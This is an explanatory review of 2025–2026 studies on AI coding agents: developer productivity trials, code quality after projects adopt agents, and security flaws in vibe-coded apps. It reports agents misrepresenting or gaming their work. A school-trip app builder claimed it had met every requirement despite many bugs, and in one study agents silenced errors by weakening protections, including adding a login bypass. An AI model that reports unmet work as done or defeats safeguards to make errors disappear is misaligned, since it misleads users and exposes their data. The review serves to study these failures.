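The developers did not notice the slowdown. Before starting, they forecast on average that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%.

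The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take a long time, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it.

The screen recordings suggest a possible reason. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said the work took less effort, which may well have made the time seem shorter.

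Later self-reports are much higher, but it is hard to know how accurate they are. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

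METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may simply do different work, but METR leans towards thinking that the earlier trial had taught them to distrust their impressions. The researchers looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of the seven had public results from their work, and the researchers were confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample also isn't representative. Outside its own network, only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

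Respondents also estimated that in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown, AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because they come from different people and value is not the same as speed. But a survey alone could not have revealed the slowdown.

### The repeat that developers did not want to join

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and 47 new ones joined. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, and METR again chose at random whether they could use AI.

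| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means tasks took less time. Both later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. METR nevertheless thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, partly because of what participants said in interviews. It calls the trial's data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

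The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to give up AI. A growing share declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it, and many who did take part held back some tasks. One developer compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two, which is 20% overall. If she keeps those two out of the trial because she would hate to do them by hand, the trial measures a saving of only 5%.

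METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mostly abandon the tasks that take long without AI, the completed tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents also made time harder to record. A developer could give an agent one task and work on something else until it finished. If the agent runs for 40 minutes and she spends ten of them writing instructions and checking the result, the task has taken either 40 minutes or ten, depending on what she counts. Because the trial compared tasks one at a time, it could not fully measure the benefit of running several agents at once.

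Most of these problems make AI's benefit look smaller than it is, so the estimates are probably too low. But METR adds that the selection effects seem to involve only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, so work completed in the same time may not be equally good.

The new recruits' measured gain was smaller than the returning developers', even though their projects included smaller, newer and less mature ones, where AI should help more if the first trial's explanations are right. The difference may be chance, since the intervals overlap so much, or the two groups may have held back different kinds of task. Either way, the second trial doesn't confirm those explanations.

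### METR's later estimates

Since then, METR has tried methods that do not require anyone to work without AI. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from January 2026 by seven members of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time staff actually spent, depending on the person.

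The person with the highest figure averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between one and about 1.5. METR treats all these figures as soft upper limits because the language model tended to estimate longer times than people did, and the records leave out work that staff chose to do without Claude Code. Some of the tasks would also never have been worth doing by hand.

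Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from the amount of code instead. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If a share β of a researcher's work used to be coding, and code output grows by a factor M while everything else stays the same, a standard economic model gives:

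growth in useful output = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output grows about 2.8 times. Extra code is worth less than it seems because a researcher also has to think, plan experiments and write. The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI allowed added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when it was allowed. Kwa allows for such differences and estimates about 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues disagree.

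METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), again randomises people but has no group without AI. Participants used either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5, and had eight hours to speed up a program that gives an AI model additional training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

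Everyone had the same task, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks best suited to AI. The pilot can't show how much faster either group was than people working by hand, but it shows how quickly older results go out of date. If one newer model can make such a difference, the slowdown with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet is weak evidence of how fast trained developers are with the agents of late 2026.

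### When there is no time to compare with

METR's first trial compared how long tasks took with AI to how long they took without it. This comparison doesn't work for people who can't program, because they couldn't complete the tasks without AI, unless the time without AI includes the time they would need to learn to program.

Including learning time gives absurd results. The clerk who copies figures from emails would count as more than 33 times as fast with an agent, because she needs three hours instead of 100 hours of learning. But she would never have spent 100 hours on a script that saves her less than nine hours a year.

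METR (2026) explains this problem in *Task Substitution and Uplift*. Suppose an engineer writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. Her old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so measured that way the gain is 50%. If she divides her time sensibly, the gain in value lies somewhere between the two.

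The two figures are close together for the engineer but can be extremely far apart for someone who could not program before, because her new tasks include things she would never have attempted. Epoch AI, a research organisation, makes a similar point about engineers working on OpenAI's Codex. Without AI, they would have built less or built it differently, so the time needed to reproduce their code by hand overstates what they gained.

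Some of the reasons for the experts' slowdown do not apply to the office manager with her booking page. She does not have a million lines of existing code that an agent could damage, and she is not a fast programmer whom it could slow down. It is reasonable to guess that an agent, if it works at all, would help her more than it helped them, but no trial here tested this. The company trials and Daniotti's study also disagree, so it is not safe to assume that gains keep growing as experience falls.

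Comparing her speed with theirs would also be unfair to the experts. Their time included reading the AI's code, rejecting more than half of its suggestions and satisfying a reviewer, while hers stops when the page seems to work, which may be before anyone has found the overlapping bookings. If she or a colleague later spends a day sorting out double-booked rooms, the time counted for the page should include that day.

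She can't rely on her own impression to judge whether AI makes her faster. Developers with years of practice at the same kind of work misjudged AI's effect on their speed by 39 percentage points, and she has even less to base an estimate on because she has never built such a page by hand.

A useful trial for people like her would compare an agent with what they would otherwise use. Researchers could give office workers a real problem to solve, offer some of them an agent and others a spreadsheet template or an hour with a developer, and check a month later who has a working tool and how much time each person has spent.

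## Late 2025 to mid-2026: code quality after projects adopt agents

From late 2025, researchers studied the public histories of GitHub projects to learn what happens to a project after months of work with an agent. Trials that time single tasks can't show this. The histories contain every saved change, and often show when a team started using an agent, because many agents leave settings files behind.

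*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), first released in November 2025, studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor. The researchers found the projects by searching for Cursor's settings files, and dated adoption from the first commit that touched one. They included only projects with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), which excludes most toy and classroom projects. Most of the 806 adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its agent was new. Cursor made the agent the default only in February 2025.

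### Matching the Cursor projects

Projects that adopt Cursor may already be growing faster than others, so comparing them with random projects would be misleading. For each month with many adoptions, He and colleagues built a model that predicted how likely a project was to adopt Cursor from the project's age and its activity in each of the previous six months, such as pull requests, active users and reported issues. Monthly figures show whether a project's activity was rising or falling, which a single month's figures would not. For each adopter, the researchers then chose up to three projects that used the same programming language, had a similar predicted likelihood and never adopted Cursor. This gave them 1,380 comparison projects.

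Even after matching, adopters averaged about four times as many pull requests as the comparison projects, although a few very large projects can dominate such averages. He and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences: they used the comparison projects and the adopters' own earlier months to estimate how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, then subtracted that estimate from what happened. They found no significant difference between the two groups' trends before adoption.

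### A short burst of output and a lasting rise in complexity

In the first month after adoption, projects made 55% more commits than expected and added three to five times as many lines of code. Commits were still 14.5% higher in the second month, but the gains disappeared after that. Over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose 29% on average, and commits did not change significantly.

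He et al. found that code quality got worse after projects adopted agents and did not recover. They measured it with SonarQube, a widely used program for inspecting code. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by about 41%. The share of duplicated code did not change significantly.

Some checks support the view that Cursor caused the increases in warnings and complexity. Both rose more in projects where the people who edited Cursor's settings had also made at least 80% of the commits. The pattern also held among very active projects, so it isn't just a result of projects falling dormant.

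However, the quality results depend on the statistical method. He and colleagues also tried two other methods. An older one showed increases too, of 18% in warnings and 26% in complexity. The other, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averages the results, showed small decreases that were not significant. He and colleagues note that many of these monthly groups had fewer than 100 projects, which makes the estimates noisy. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because this method's 95% intervals do not overlap with the main method's. For complexity, they run from about 23% lower to 20% higher, compared with 27% to 57% higher. The methods also differ in whether they adjust for changes in a project after adoption, such as its growing size. For these reasons, He and colleagues advise caution about the quality results. The burst of new code appears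 with all three methods.

### How added complexity could slow later work

He and colleagues suspected that the burst faded partly because the new code made further work harder. This is hard to test by comparing code complexity with output, because each affects the other. A team that writes a lot of code in March also has more complex code by the end of the month, and a product launch could raise both.

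They dealt with this in several steps. They began with a model that predicts a project's output in one month from its condition the month before. In simplified form:

log(lines added next month) = a × log(lines added this month) + b × log(complexity this month) + c × (1 if the project has adopted Cursor, otherwise 0) + other factors

The other factors include the size of the code and the number of contributors. The researchers then analysed changes from month to month, which removes lasting differences between projects, such as a team's skill. Finally, they used only the part of complexity they could predict from its values two and three months earlier. A launch this month can't have affected those earlier values, so it should not distort the result.

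The estimate of b was −0.718, so if complexity doubles while everything else stays the same, the project adds about 39% fewer lines the next month (2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61). More warnings also predicted less output. The estimate of c was 1.044, so adopting Cursor multiplied the lines added by about 2.8.

Complexity appears to slow projects down, but not enough to explain why the burst ended. A 41% rise in complexity would cut the next month's output by about 22%. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the whole gain from Cursor. He and colleagues think many developers probably also started out enthusiastic about Cursor, became frustrated when it failed on harder work and used it less. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still changing Cursor's settings, which fits that explanation.

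The model also uses lines added as its measure of output, but a team that spends a month simplifying its code may add few lines and still do useful work.

### Projects that already used AI editors

Many of the projects in the Cursor study were probably already using other AI tools. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, January 2026) tested whether earlier AI use changes the effect of an agent. It covered agents that can open pull requests themselves, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code, and dated adoption from a project's first pull request from an agent. Every adopter had at least ten pull requests from agents and at least ten stars.

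They then divided the projects by whether they contained settings files for an AI editor, such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot. In "agent-first" projects they found no such files at any time. "Editor-first" projects had them before the agent's first pull request. The table shows the average change after projects adopted an agent, compared with matched projects that had no agent.

| | Agent-first | Editor-first |
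|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 401 | 117 |
| Comparison projects | 606 | 73 |
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

In agent-first projects, the gain in output lasted longer than in the Cursor study. Lines added more than tripled in the month of adoption and were still at least 49% above the expected level in each of the next six months. In editor-first projects, output rose only briefly, but complexity still increased. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these teams had already gained what they could from AI. These projects were also more popular and handled more pull requests, so review time may have limited their output.

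The editor-first results are much less certain. With only 117 projects and 73 for comparison, the 95% interval for lines added runs from about 35% fewer to 36% more, so the true effect could be a substantial gain or loss. Two months before the first agent pull request, complexity in this group was already significantly higher than expected, so something other than the agent may explain part of the 43%. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge such differences before adoption as a limitation.

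The study also isn't fully independent evidence that agents make code more complex. All three of its authors worked on the Cursor study, and both studies use the same main statistical method. If that method overstates the rise in complexity, both studies' estimates are too high.

### Written instructions for agents

Averages can hide large differences between teams. For example, teams differ in whether they keep written instructions in the project for agents to read before they start work. A typical file might cover how the code fits together, which style to follow and which checks to run before finishing.

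In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) sorted the projects from the January study by whether they had files containing instructions or settings for AI tools in November 2025. They used a program to do this, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers for 34 of 35 projects. The main comparison used only agent-first projects, and 182 of the 396 that the researchers could still find had such files.

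In projects without the files, complexity rose by 53% after they adopted the agent, compared with 27% in projects with them. Warnings rose by 24% in projects without the files and 14% in projects with them. Projects with the files had these smaller increases even though their lines added rose more, by 69% compared with 48%. Their commits rose somewhat less.

The study's design does not support the conclusion that a few pages of instructions halve the damage to quality. Only 3.8% of the agent-first projects with instruction files, or about seven projects, had them before adopting the agent. The rest added them while quality was changing or afterwards, so the change in quality may have affected which teams wrote them. Some teams may have written instructions because the agent was producing bad code, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue would make the files look less helpful than they are.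 But teams whose agents were working well may also have been more willing to write them, which would make the files look more helpful than they are.

The teams that wrote instructions may also review code more strictly or use better models. Their projects were more popular, with a median of 174 stars compared with 55 across the full sample. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say their results generate hypotheses but do not show cause and effect.

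The difference between the groups could also be due to chance. The two estimates for complexity differ by 0.19 on the study's logarithmic scale. If the estimates are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.14, so a 95% interval includes zero. The evidence for a difference in warnings is weaker, partly because warnings in projects without files were already elevated before they adopted the agent.

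Writing instruction files for an agent takes little effort, so a team may reasonably try it without stronger evidence. To test whether the files help, researchers would need to give them to a random half of projects before an agent starts work.

### When another developer takes over the code

All these studies infer maintenance problems from measurements of code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested maintenance directly by asking developers to change code someone else had written. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers.

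In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of the finished versions at random and had to extend it without AI. Forty worked on AI-assisted code and 35 on code written without AI. None had seen the code before, so their times should reflect how easy it was to understand and change.

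The median time was 136 minutes for AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the rest. The 37-minute difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code. The finished code scored about the same for quality in both groups, and its tests covered about the same share of the program.

The experiment is good evidence against a very large slowdown, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase. With 75, they had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The recorded times were also imprecise, because about half of participants took breaks and many of them later estimated how long they had worked.

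The results of Borg's study need not conflict with the project studies. Its participants used late-2024 tools, mostly GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and none handed the whole task to an agent. The application had only about 2,500 lines of code, and the second developer took over after only one feature had been added, so problems that build up over months in a large project would not appear. The second phase also included only code that had passed a set of tests, so nobody had to repair a feature that did not work.

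Developers who received AI-assisted code did not take measurably longer than the others, but 55% of them made an already complicated block of code more complicated, compared with 31% of the others. This suggests why complexity scores and working time can differ. These developers may have left more work for the next person, but the experiment did not measure that.

### Do the scores rise only because there is more code?

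A project's total complexity and number of warnings usually grow as people add code, even if the new code is as good as the old. When He and colleagues accounted for the growth in code in the Cursor study, they found that adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. The agent had helped people write more code, with about as many possible faults per line as before.

Complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects without Cursor. This is much less than the 41% in the main comparison, which also adjusted for code size, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. The 9% comes from a model that adjusts for the previous month's complexity, so it may be a short-term effect that builds up over time. Code size seems to explain most of the rise in warnings, but some of the rise in complexity is probably due to how Cursor's code is written.

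Measuring code quality by flaws per line can be misleading when the amount of code is growing. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that adopted agents with 77 similar ones that did not. It counted flaws in how the parts of a program depend on one another, such as two parts that each need the other to work. After adoption, flaws per thousand lines fell by 6.7%. But the number of flaws hardly changed (+1.1%, not significant) while the amount of code grew by 12.8%, so the rate fell because the programs grew, not because the agents had repaired their structure.

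That result is still mildly reassuring because the larger programs did not have significantly more structural flaws. But the study followed projects for only six months after adoption, and such flaws may take longer to develop.

More code can be a burden even if each line is good, because somebody has to understand and update it. In Borg's experiment, four developers with AI each added more than 2,000 lines for the first feature, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a ready-made library for styling the page. That developer's code received the second-highest quality score in that phase. A score that averages quality across a project does not measure the extra work of maintaining so much more code.

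### Do the scores predict real trouble?

Complexity and warning counts are useful measures only if they are related to problems that people actually have. A 30% rise in warnings does not mean 30% more bugs, because warnings cover many kinds of issues. In a sample examined by He et al., warnings about naming, leftover code, complexity and style increased most after projects adopted Cursor. Warnings about faulty logic and security also increased, but by much less. Larsen and Moghaddam cite a study in which 33.8% of warnings never occurred together with a structural flaw.

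Complexity has somewhat better support, because it predicted lower output in the Cursor study. Borg and colleagues cite earlier work that linked low scores on CodeHealth, a measure that penalises complicated code among other things, to higher maintenance costs and more defects. However, Borg works for CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth. Those findings also may not apply to the SonarQube scores in the project studies, because CodeHealth matched experts' judgements of maintainability better than SonarQube's maintainability rating did in tests by Borg and others.

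A more direct sign of trouble is when a team reverts, or undoes, a change. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days, using data from December 2024 to July 2025. Teams reverted 11.5% of people's pull requests, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate. Agents' code also did not need more follow-up changes per line than people's code.

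These figures suggest that rising complexity had not yet led to a wave of failed changes. They are weaker evidence about which agent writes better code, because developers chose which tasks to give each one, and Codex may have received easier work. The human pull requests also came from only 810 of the 2,807 projects, so the comparison partly reflects differences between projects. All the pull requests in this part of the study had been merged, usually after someone had judged them good enough, so the worst agent code may have been excluded. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages that developers wrote when saving changes, which misses cases where someone rewrote the code without saying so.

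The follow-up figures also have the problem that Larsen and Moghaddam describe. Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's, so the same number of later fixes gives a much lower rate per line. But the number of follow-up changes, before dividing by lines, was similar for most agents and people, and lower for Copilot.

Complexity scores are also limited for vibe coding because they are meant to show how hard code is for a person to understand. If an agent will make all the later changes, it matters more whether the agent can still work with the code. METR's first trial gave some reason for concern because AI seemed to struggle in large, complicated projects, but it tested early-2025 models. None of the project studies measured whether complex code makes an agent slower or more likely to fail.

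### Who ran these projects

People who can program appear to have run most of these projects. Researchers did not ask the owners about their training, but the selection rules favoured established software. The median project in the Cursor study had 209 commits, three contributors and 51 stars. Kraishan included only projects with more than 100 stars. At least a quarter of the projects in the Cursor study had at most one identified contributor. Some of these smaller projects may well belong to people without training, but the data do not show how those people's projects fared.

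Applying the 41% rise in complexity to the office manager's booking page would be wrong, because a page for two meeting rooms may stay small enough for an agent to handle no matter how untidy its code is.

If the page keeps growing, she may be worse off than the developers in these studies, who could notice when an agent had written far more code than a feature needed and then reject or simplify it. She sees only that the feature works. She could copy a ready-made instruction file into her project, but she could not easily tell whether the agent was following it. If the code becomes too tangled for the agent to change safely, she would have to find a developer or start again.

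## 2025 and 2026: errors and security holes the builder cannot see

Suppose the office manager asks her agent to add lunch orders to the booking page. Colleagues should be able to choose a sandwich, enter any allergies and press a button, and the page should total what the company owes the caterer each month. In the new version, the button does nothing, the monthly total includes cancelled orders, and strangers on the internet can read every order in the database.

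She finds the broken button the first time she presses it. The wrong total is a silent failure, because €412 is believable for a month of sandwiches. She will notice it only if she adds up the orders herself or the caterer's invoice shows a different amount. The open database produces no wrong results, so she and her colleagues could use the page for years without noticing the problem.

Running a program reveals a fault only if the user does something that triggers it and knows what should have happened. The office manager triggers the wrong total every month but doesn't know the right one. She knows that strangers should not see her colleagues' allergies, but she does nothing on the page that tests whether they can.

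Many AI-built apps store their data with Supabase, a database hosting company, and the page in each visitor's browser can fetch records from there directly. Database rules, called row-level security, decide which records each visitor may see. If the rules are missing or too permissive, visitors can fetch records they shouldn't see, but the page looks the same.

### Programs that run and give the wrong answer

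An agent can often repair a crash by itself because it sees an error message, but a wrong total produces no such message. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, measured how much this matters in code for statistical analysis. They gave six models 40 tasks in Stata, R and Python, with or without a related code example in the prompt. The models worked either as chatbots, which only wrote the script, or as agents, which could also run it, revise it and decide when to stop. In another version of the abstract, they name two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

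The chatbots succeeded 84% of the time and the agents 97%. Most of the gain came from letting the chatbot revise its script. Agents removed almost all loud failures, in which the script did not run or did not return every result, but only about half of the silent ones.

These figures imply that in 100 attempts, the chatbots' code visibly failed roughly ten times and ran but gave wrong results five or six times. The agents' code failed about three times, mostly by running and giving wrong results. A script that runs is therefore more likely to be right if an agent wrote it. But the user gets almost no warning of the agents' remaining errors, and Galiani and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to check code that seems to work.

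The code example made less difference to agents than to chatbots, so people who could not supply one are at less of a disadvantage with agents. However, the study tested models on set tasks with known answers. The office manager's requests are vaguer, and she may miss an implausible result that an economist might notice, so her rate of silent failures could well be higher than 3%.

Errors also add up over longer work, as they do in spreadsheets. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of 54 published papers, with three attempts at each. It reports that Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, always executed the code but got every result in a paper right only 78% of the time.

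Asking an agent to try again may not expose a silent failure. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) covers 250 attempts by GPT-5 to fix real bugs in open-source software. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% worked. When a model failed every attempt at a task, its wrong fixes were unusually similar, because it kept misreading the task in the same way. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the 44% is weak evidence of how well current models perform. But the similarity of the wrong fixes is a good reason not to treat two matching answers from the same model as confirmation.

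### What testing found in a school-trip app

The professor of primary-school studies who built an app in Romanian with Google AI Studio wanted it to manage school trips. Her specification ran to several hundred words and required, for example, that classes have 10 to 27 pupils and that only pupils from a class could join its trips. Her co-author, a database expert, added four technical requirements to reduce the risk of serious bugs. According to *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*, the tool built the app in about seven minutes and reported that it had met every requirement.

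Testing took the two of them more than 24 working hours. The expert checked the design of the database, and the professor checked how the app behaved. They found that:

- the on-screen list of pupils who had not paid in time included everyone on the trip;
- two tables of totals had their headings shifted by one column, so numbers appeared under the wrong names;
- the app checked birth dates chosen from a calendar but not dates typed by hand, so it accepted pupils born in the future;
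- a pupil's age stayed the same after someone corrected the birth date;
- a trip could take place in 2030 or in the year 1, and users could enter the same trip twice.

The shifted headings are easy to see. Someone found the missing check on birth dates only by entering dates that made no sense, which a teacher in a hurry is unlikely to do on purpose. The pair left the rule about duplicate trips out of the specification to see whether the tool would add it unprompted.

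The pair say in their introduction that they will describe how the bugs were corrected, but they report no fixes. They plan to send their list to Google AI Studio and describe the new version in a later paper. They also conclude that the code enforces all the requested rules, which contradicts their finding about birth dates.

One mostly working app is too little evidence for the paper's claim that almost anybody can vibe code, especially since the professor chose the project, had just finished an online AI course and had an expert to help her. The expert built a rival version by hand in about four hours, and the testing took six times as long as that. Most people would do less testing than the two researchers did for their paper.

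Neither of them tested whether outsiders could read the data. The published app contained data about invented pupils, but in real use it would hold children's names and dates of birth.

### Exposed data in Lovable apps and on Moltbook

The best-known security case of 2025 involved Lovable, a Swedish platform that builds web apps from a conversation. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for its competitor Replit, found the same flaw in 170 of 1,645 Lovable apps. *Bad Vibes Code* reports that it exposed users' names, email addresses and financial information. The official vulnerability record, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), lists inadequate row-level security as the cause and rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Strangers could change records as well as read them. Palmer's count does not measure how many people viewed the exposed data.

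Lovable disputes the record because its customers accept responsibility for protecting their own apps' data. That is reasonable for professional developers, who can check the database rules, but a customer who has never heard of row-level security has no way to act on that responsibility. Lovable later added a security scanner.

In 2026 something similar happened to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder said he had not written a single line of its code. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's Supabase database. The database held private messages between agents, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for programs. Anyone could have taken over any agent's account. The founder may know how to program, so the case is evidence about unreviewed code more than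 about untrained builders.

Builders also depend on the platform's own security. OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, describes a fault in Lovable's own systems, rather than in a single app, that exposed chat histories, source code and customer records from thousands of projects. Lovable denied that there had been a data breach. Customers could not have fixed a fault of this kind themselves.

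The cases closest to the office manager's became known in May 2026. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access, while looking for AI tools that employees used without permission, found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company data. Some of the tools made new apps public unless the user changed a setting. Axios confirmed several cases, including a shipping company's app with details of expected vessels. Here the code might have been faultless, but the builder did not know that the page was public.

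In September 2026, the security company UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without logging in, and more than half contained personal data (Loupia, 2026, *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*). UpGuard had checked about 300,000 websites, according to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, so roughly 5% had databases that anyone could read. UpGuard blames apps made by coding agents, but it checked sites that use Supabase in general, and professionals use Supabase too.

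The German company Crissy Field studied only Lovable projects, using a public web archive covering December 2025 to September 2026. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 24,664 of the 34,545 projects that used Supabase sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. This is often harmless, since an online shop, for example, has to show its products to everyone. In 7,403 projects, or 21% of those using Supabase, the records included email addresses. Some may be contact addresses that the owners meant to publish, but one forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles, and other apps exposed over 200,000 chat messages.

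Palmer counted apps with a particular flaw, while Crissy Field counted apps that sent out email addresses for any reason. The difference between Palmer's 10% in 2025 and Crissy Field's 21% therefore doesn't show that Lovable apps have become less safe. Crissy Field's scan does show that the problem was still widespread more than a year after Palmer's discovery.

### How often agent-written code has security faults

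Counts of open databases miss every other kind of security fault. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured a wider range of faults by giving agents 186 features to add to real open-source projects. The requests described only what each feature should do, as a user who knows nothing about security would. One set of tests then checked whether the feature worked, and another checked whether it was secure.

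The best-performing combination, Claude 4 Sonnet in a program called SWE-agent, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%. About four in five working solutions therefore had a security fault. In one example, the response time of a password check varied slightly, which could have let an attacker find out which usernames existed. Somebody trying the login page would not notice this fault, because the page still accepted the right password and rejected the wrong one.

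That rate is much too high to apply to ordinary requests. Zhao and colleagues chose only features that human programmers had once built insecurely, so every task had a known way to introduce a security hole. The projects were also large, averaging 236,000 lines of code.

They also tested Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3 Pro. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro produced working code for 37% of the tasks, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on tasks that all four models solved, its code was secure 21% of the time, averaged across three agent programs, compared with 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks with any one program, so the security comparison rests on few cases. The results suggest that a model can get much better at writing working code without getting clearly better at writing secure code.

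Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) give a more direct estimate for vibe coding in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They collected 9,041 apps from GitHub in which Claude Code or Lovable had written at least 90% of the code, and randomly chose 200 web apps that were online. AI auditors searched the code for flaws, and the researchers counted a flaw only if two of them agreed that an attacker could exploit it. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, about two-thirds of which were of high or critical severity. Of the 200 apps, 91% had at least one flaw, and 64% let people see or do things they should not have been allowed to.

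More than half of the flaws broke a security rule that wasn't in the request, such as storing passwords in scrambled form. Someone without training can't ask for a rule she doesn't know exists. Another 8% arose when the agent removed an error by weakening a protection. In one app, the agent responded to a login problem by adding a second login that bypassed the first. People who paste in error messages until the errors stop, as many non-developers do, are particularly at risk because the app seems to improve just as it becomes unsafe.

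About 6% of the flaws depended on a step the agent left to the user. One app exported database backups. Its owner, who apparently did not know to exclude them, uploaded them to a public GitHub page along with users' email addresses.

Deng and colleagues had no comparison group of human-written apps, so the 91% doesn't show that AI makes apps less safe. They also don't know how much training the builders had. People who publish their code on GitHub are probably more technical than the office manager, and their apps were larger than hers, with a median of about 8,000 lines across the whole collection. The 15 apps with 5,000 lines or fewer had fewer flaws, but still averaged about two each.

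### Can agents and platforms catch the faults?

Agents can now test their own work and platforms scan apps automatically, so users may no longer have to find every fault themselves. Deng and colleagues tested part of this argument. They took 70 of the flaws they had found, restored each app to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each case three times in each of eight settings. The standard setting used GPT-5.6 Terra with a short request like one a non-expert might write, and the other seven each changed one thing.

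| Change from the standard setting | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Request says the code must be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has added security instructions | 11.9% |
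| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking the agent to review its changes hardly helped. Telling it that the code had to be ready for production more than halved the rate, and anyone can add that to a request. Detailed technical instructions made things worse, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less judgement. A non-developer who copies a detailed technical prompt from the internet may therefore end up with a less secure app.

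The stronger model did no better than the standard one, although the weaker one did worse. The 25.7% doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Terra avoids three-quarters of security flaws. The researchers picked cases in which an agent had already produced a flaw, and agents vary so much from run to run that some of these flaws would probably have disappeared if the original model had been run again. The experiment also didn't count unrelated flaws the agent might have added.

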